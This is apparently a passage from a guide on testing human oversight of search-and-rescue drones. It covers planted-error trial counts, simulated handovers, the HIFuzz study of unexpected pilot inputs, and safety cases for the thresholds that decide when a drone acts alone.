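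When a supervisor misses a planted error, the tester should find out why. Based on the five conditions for successful oversight listed by Gaube and colleagues, the tester can ask whether the information was available to her, whether she noticed it, whether she interpreted it correctly, whether she had the skill and authority to act, and whether the intervention was workable at that moment. For example, if the picture was too small to show the difference between a log and a swimmer, more training won't help.

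Suppose the department wants to show that a commander misses fewer than 1% of such errors. If her true miss rate were 1%, the chance that she would get through *n* trials without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She therefore needs 299 trials without a single miss. If the department allows a miss or two, it needs more trials:

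| Misses allowed | Trials to show a miss rate below 5% | Trials to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The department has to choose a row before the test starts, because adding trials after each miss until the result looked good would give the supervisor extra chances to pass.

Even a commander who misses only 0.5% of errors, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. If one alert in 20 is a planted error, 299 trials require 5,980 alerts, which would take about 100 hours at one alert a minute. Testing snow, glare and dusk separately would take three times as long.

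Ten commanders could split the trials, 30 each, but the result would then describe the group rather than each commander. If nine of them never missed an error and the tenth missed 5%, the group would still have a 21% chance of missing none.

### Simulated handovers

To test handovers, the department can seat a commander at her usual console, connect it to simulated drones, and have one drone request a decision at an unpredictable moment. The tester measures the time from the drone's alert until her decision takes effect, and checks whether the decision was right. The test needs both measures because the assistant in the Austin school bus case answered quickly enough but gave the wrong answer.

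The requirement might be that the commander completes at least 95% of handovers within 20 seconds. By the same arithmetic as before, 59 handovers in a row within that limit would show this with 95% confidence. To cover difficult moments, some requests should arrive while she is dealing with other alerts, and all the drones should meet fog at once in at least one run. The tester can also pause the simulation and ask her where each drone is and what it is doing, since she may click the right button by luck even if she has lost track of them.

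In some test runs, the commander should deliberately leave a request unanswered. The tester then checks that the drone does what the requirement specifies and that the commander's screen shows it. These runs test the software, so the result doesn't depend on the commander's skill.

### Unexpected human inputs

Handover tests usually assume that the person uses the controls as the designers intended. *HIFuzz* drops this assumption because of an incident in spring 2023, when one of the research team's drones crossed the boundary of its permitted area and climbed to 734 feet, although the legal limit was 400. The pilot, who normally only supervised, had not set what the drone should do at the boundary, had left the throttle in the wrong position and reacted too late. The team considered it short-sighted to blame the pilot and looked for weaknesses in the design.

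They adapted fuzz testing, in which software feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs to find the ones that make it fail. Here the inputs were human actions, such as moving the throttle or changing the flight mode at an unsuitable moment. The tests had three levels:

1. **Simulated person, simulated drone.** Software carried out the human actions in 700 simulated flights, in various combinations of flight mode, throttle position, wind and boundary settings.
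2. **Real person, simulated drone.** The researchers sorted the 700 results into nine groups and selected 29 tests, looking especially for abnormal results and borderline cases. Two of them then repeated these with a real handheld controller.
3. **Real person, real drone.** After a safety assessment, they flew one test outdoors, which confirmed that they had fixed a fault.

The researchers judged 19 of the 29 tests at the second level problematic and sorted the problems into eight types. In some tests, the drone's software did not respond to the pilot. In others, the drone changed its flight mode without alerting anyone. The controller also let the pilot select a mode in which the drone no longer responded to the controller.

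Some of the results show that a requirement for a stop button leaves much unspecified. In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch that cuts the motors. One drone landed immediately, as intended. Another flew back to its starting point, and the third drone's autopilot counteracted the command until the drone crashed. A tester who pressed the switch only once might have seen the correct response and approved the switch.

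The tests also led the researchers to change the division of work. In five of the 29, the pilot's controls were in the wrong position. The drone would only start with the throttle fully down, but the throttle had to be in the middle in case the pilot took over later. Pilots therefore had to move it during take-off while watching several drones. To remove this task, the researchers changed the software so that the drone could take off with the throttle in the middle. They also added a warning for a wrong position.

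The researchers picked out tests that looked interesting, so 19 out of 29 is not a failure rate. Four reviewers initially agreed on only 17 of the results and had to discuss the other 12. The 700 simulated flights covered less than half a percent of about 160,000 possible combinations. A phone app told the participants when to perform each action, so the tests show what happens after a mistake but not how often people make it. The researchers tested the role of the pilot with the handheld controller and left the mission commander for later work.

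Simulation can also miss problems. The same researchers' drones had a fault that occurred in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator.

### Behaviour under test and "safe enough"

A commander who knows that an exercise contains planted errors will probably look for them. The exercise then measures how well she can perform, which may be much better than how she performs in the third hour of an uneventful search. Uber's safety driver, for example, would probably have watched the road during an announced test.

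The department could tell commanders that planted errors may appear on any shift, without announcing when. Commanders would then behave more as they normally do, but a false sighting during a real rescue could distract a commander from a real sighting. The software would have to limit planted errors to training flights and quiet patrols, and cancel each one before anyone sent a boat. The results would therefore still be weak evidence of how she behaves in an emergency. As a partial check, the department could compare her results in announced and unannounced tests. If she catches 98% of planted errors in the first and 85% in the second, the department should use the lower figure.

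Someone has to choose the acceptable miss rate, because even a perfect measurement would not settle it. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as an activity that mitigates risks "sufficiently", but give no figure. A fire department could compare its drones and commander with firefighters who search the river without drones, with drones that have no commander, or with the best result anyone has achieved. A system might pass the first comparison and fail the other two. The requirements document should state the acceptable miss rate and name the person who chose the standard.

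### A safety case for the thresholds

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The *HIFuzz* researchers wrote one before their field test, in a notation that connects each claim to the evidence for it. For a division of decisions, the safety case has to justify the thresholds that determine when the machine acts alone, when it asks and when it does nothing:

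| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The threshold follows from the harm that each mistake causes | The calculation, the costs in it and the name of the manager who approved them |
| Scores near the threshold are accurate enough | Labelled pictures from every condition in which the drones may fly |
| The commander judges the pictures she receives well enough | Tests with the mix of pictures that this threshold produces |
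| She can answer all the requests in time | Simulated handovers, including fog over the whole river |
| The department has dealt with people who score below the lowest threshold | The model's measured miss rate, and either a second search or a signed acceptance of the risk |

The evidence may be consistent with a wide range of thresholds. In the earlier example, the threshold for tracking without asking fell from 0.80 to 0.40 if the commander rejected 1% of victims, and to 0.13 if she rejected 5%. If she has confirmed 59 pictures of victims in a row, this shows only that she rejects fewer than 5%, so the right threshold could be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.80. With 299 pictures, the range narrows to 0.40 to 0.80. A safety case that gives a single threshold should therefore also show what happens if her true error rate is the highest the evidence allows.

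The separate claims also have to add up to the system goal. If the model raises an alert for 95% of visible victims, the commander confirms 99% of those alerts, and 95% of her confirmations arrive in time, the share of visible victims who get a timely confirmation is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.89

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and it leaves out victims whom no camera could see. If the goal is 95%, the system falls short, even though the model and the commander may each have met their own requirements.

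A safety case can also settle when to repeat the tests, which Langer, Lazar and Baum found unclear, by naming in advance the changes that would make the old results unreliable:

> If the model version, a threshold or the number of drones per commander changes, then the fire department shall repeat the planted-error and handover tests before it uses the drones in a rescue.
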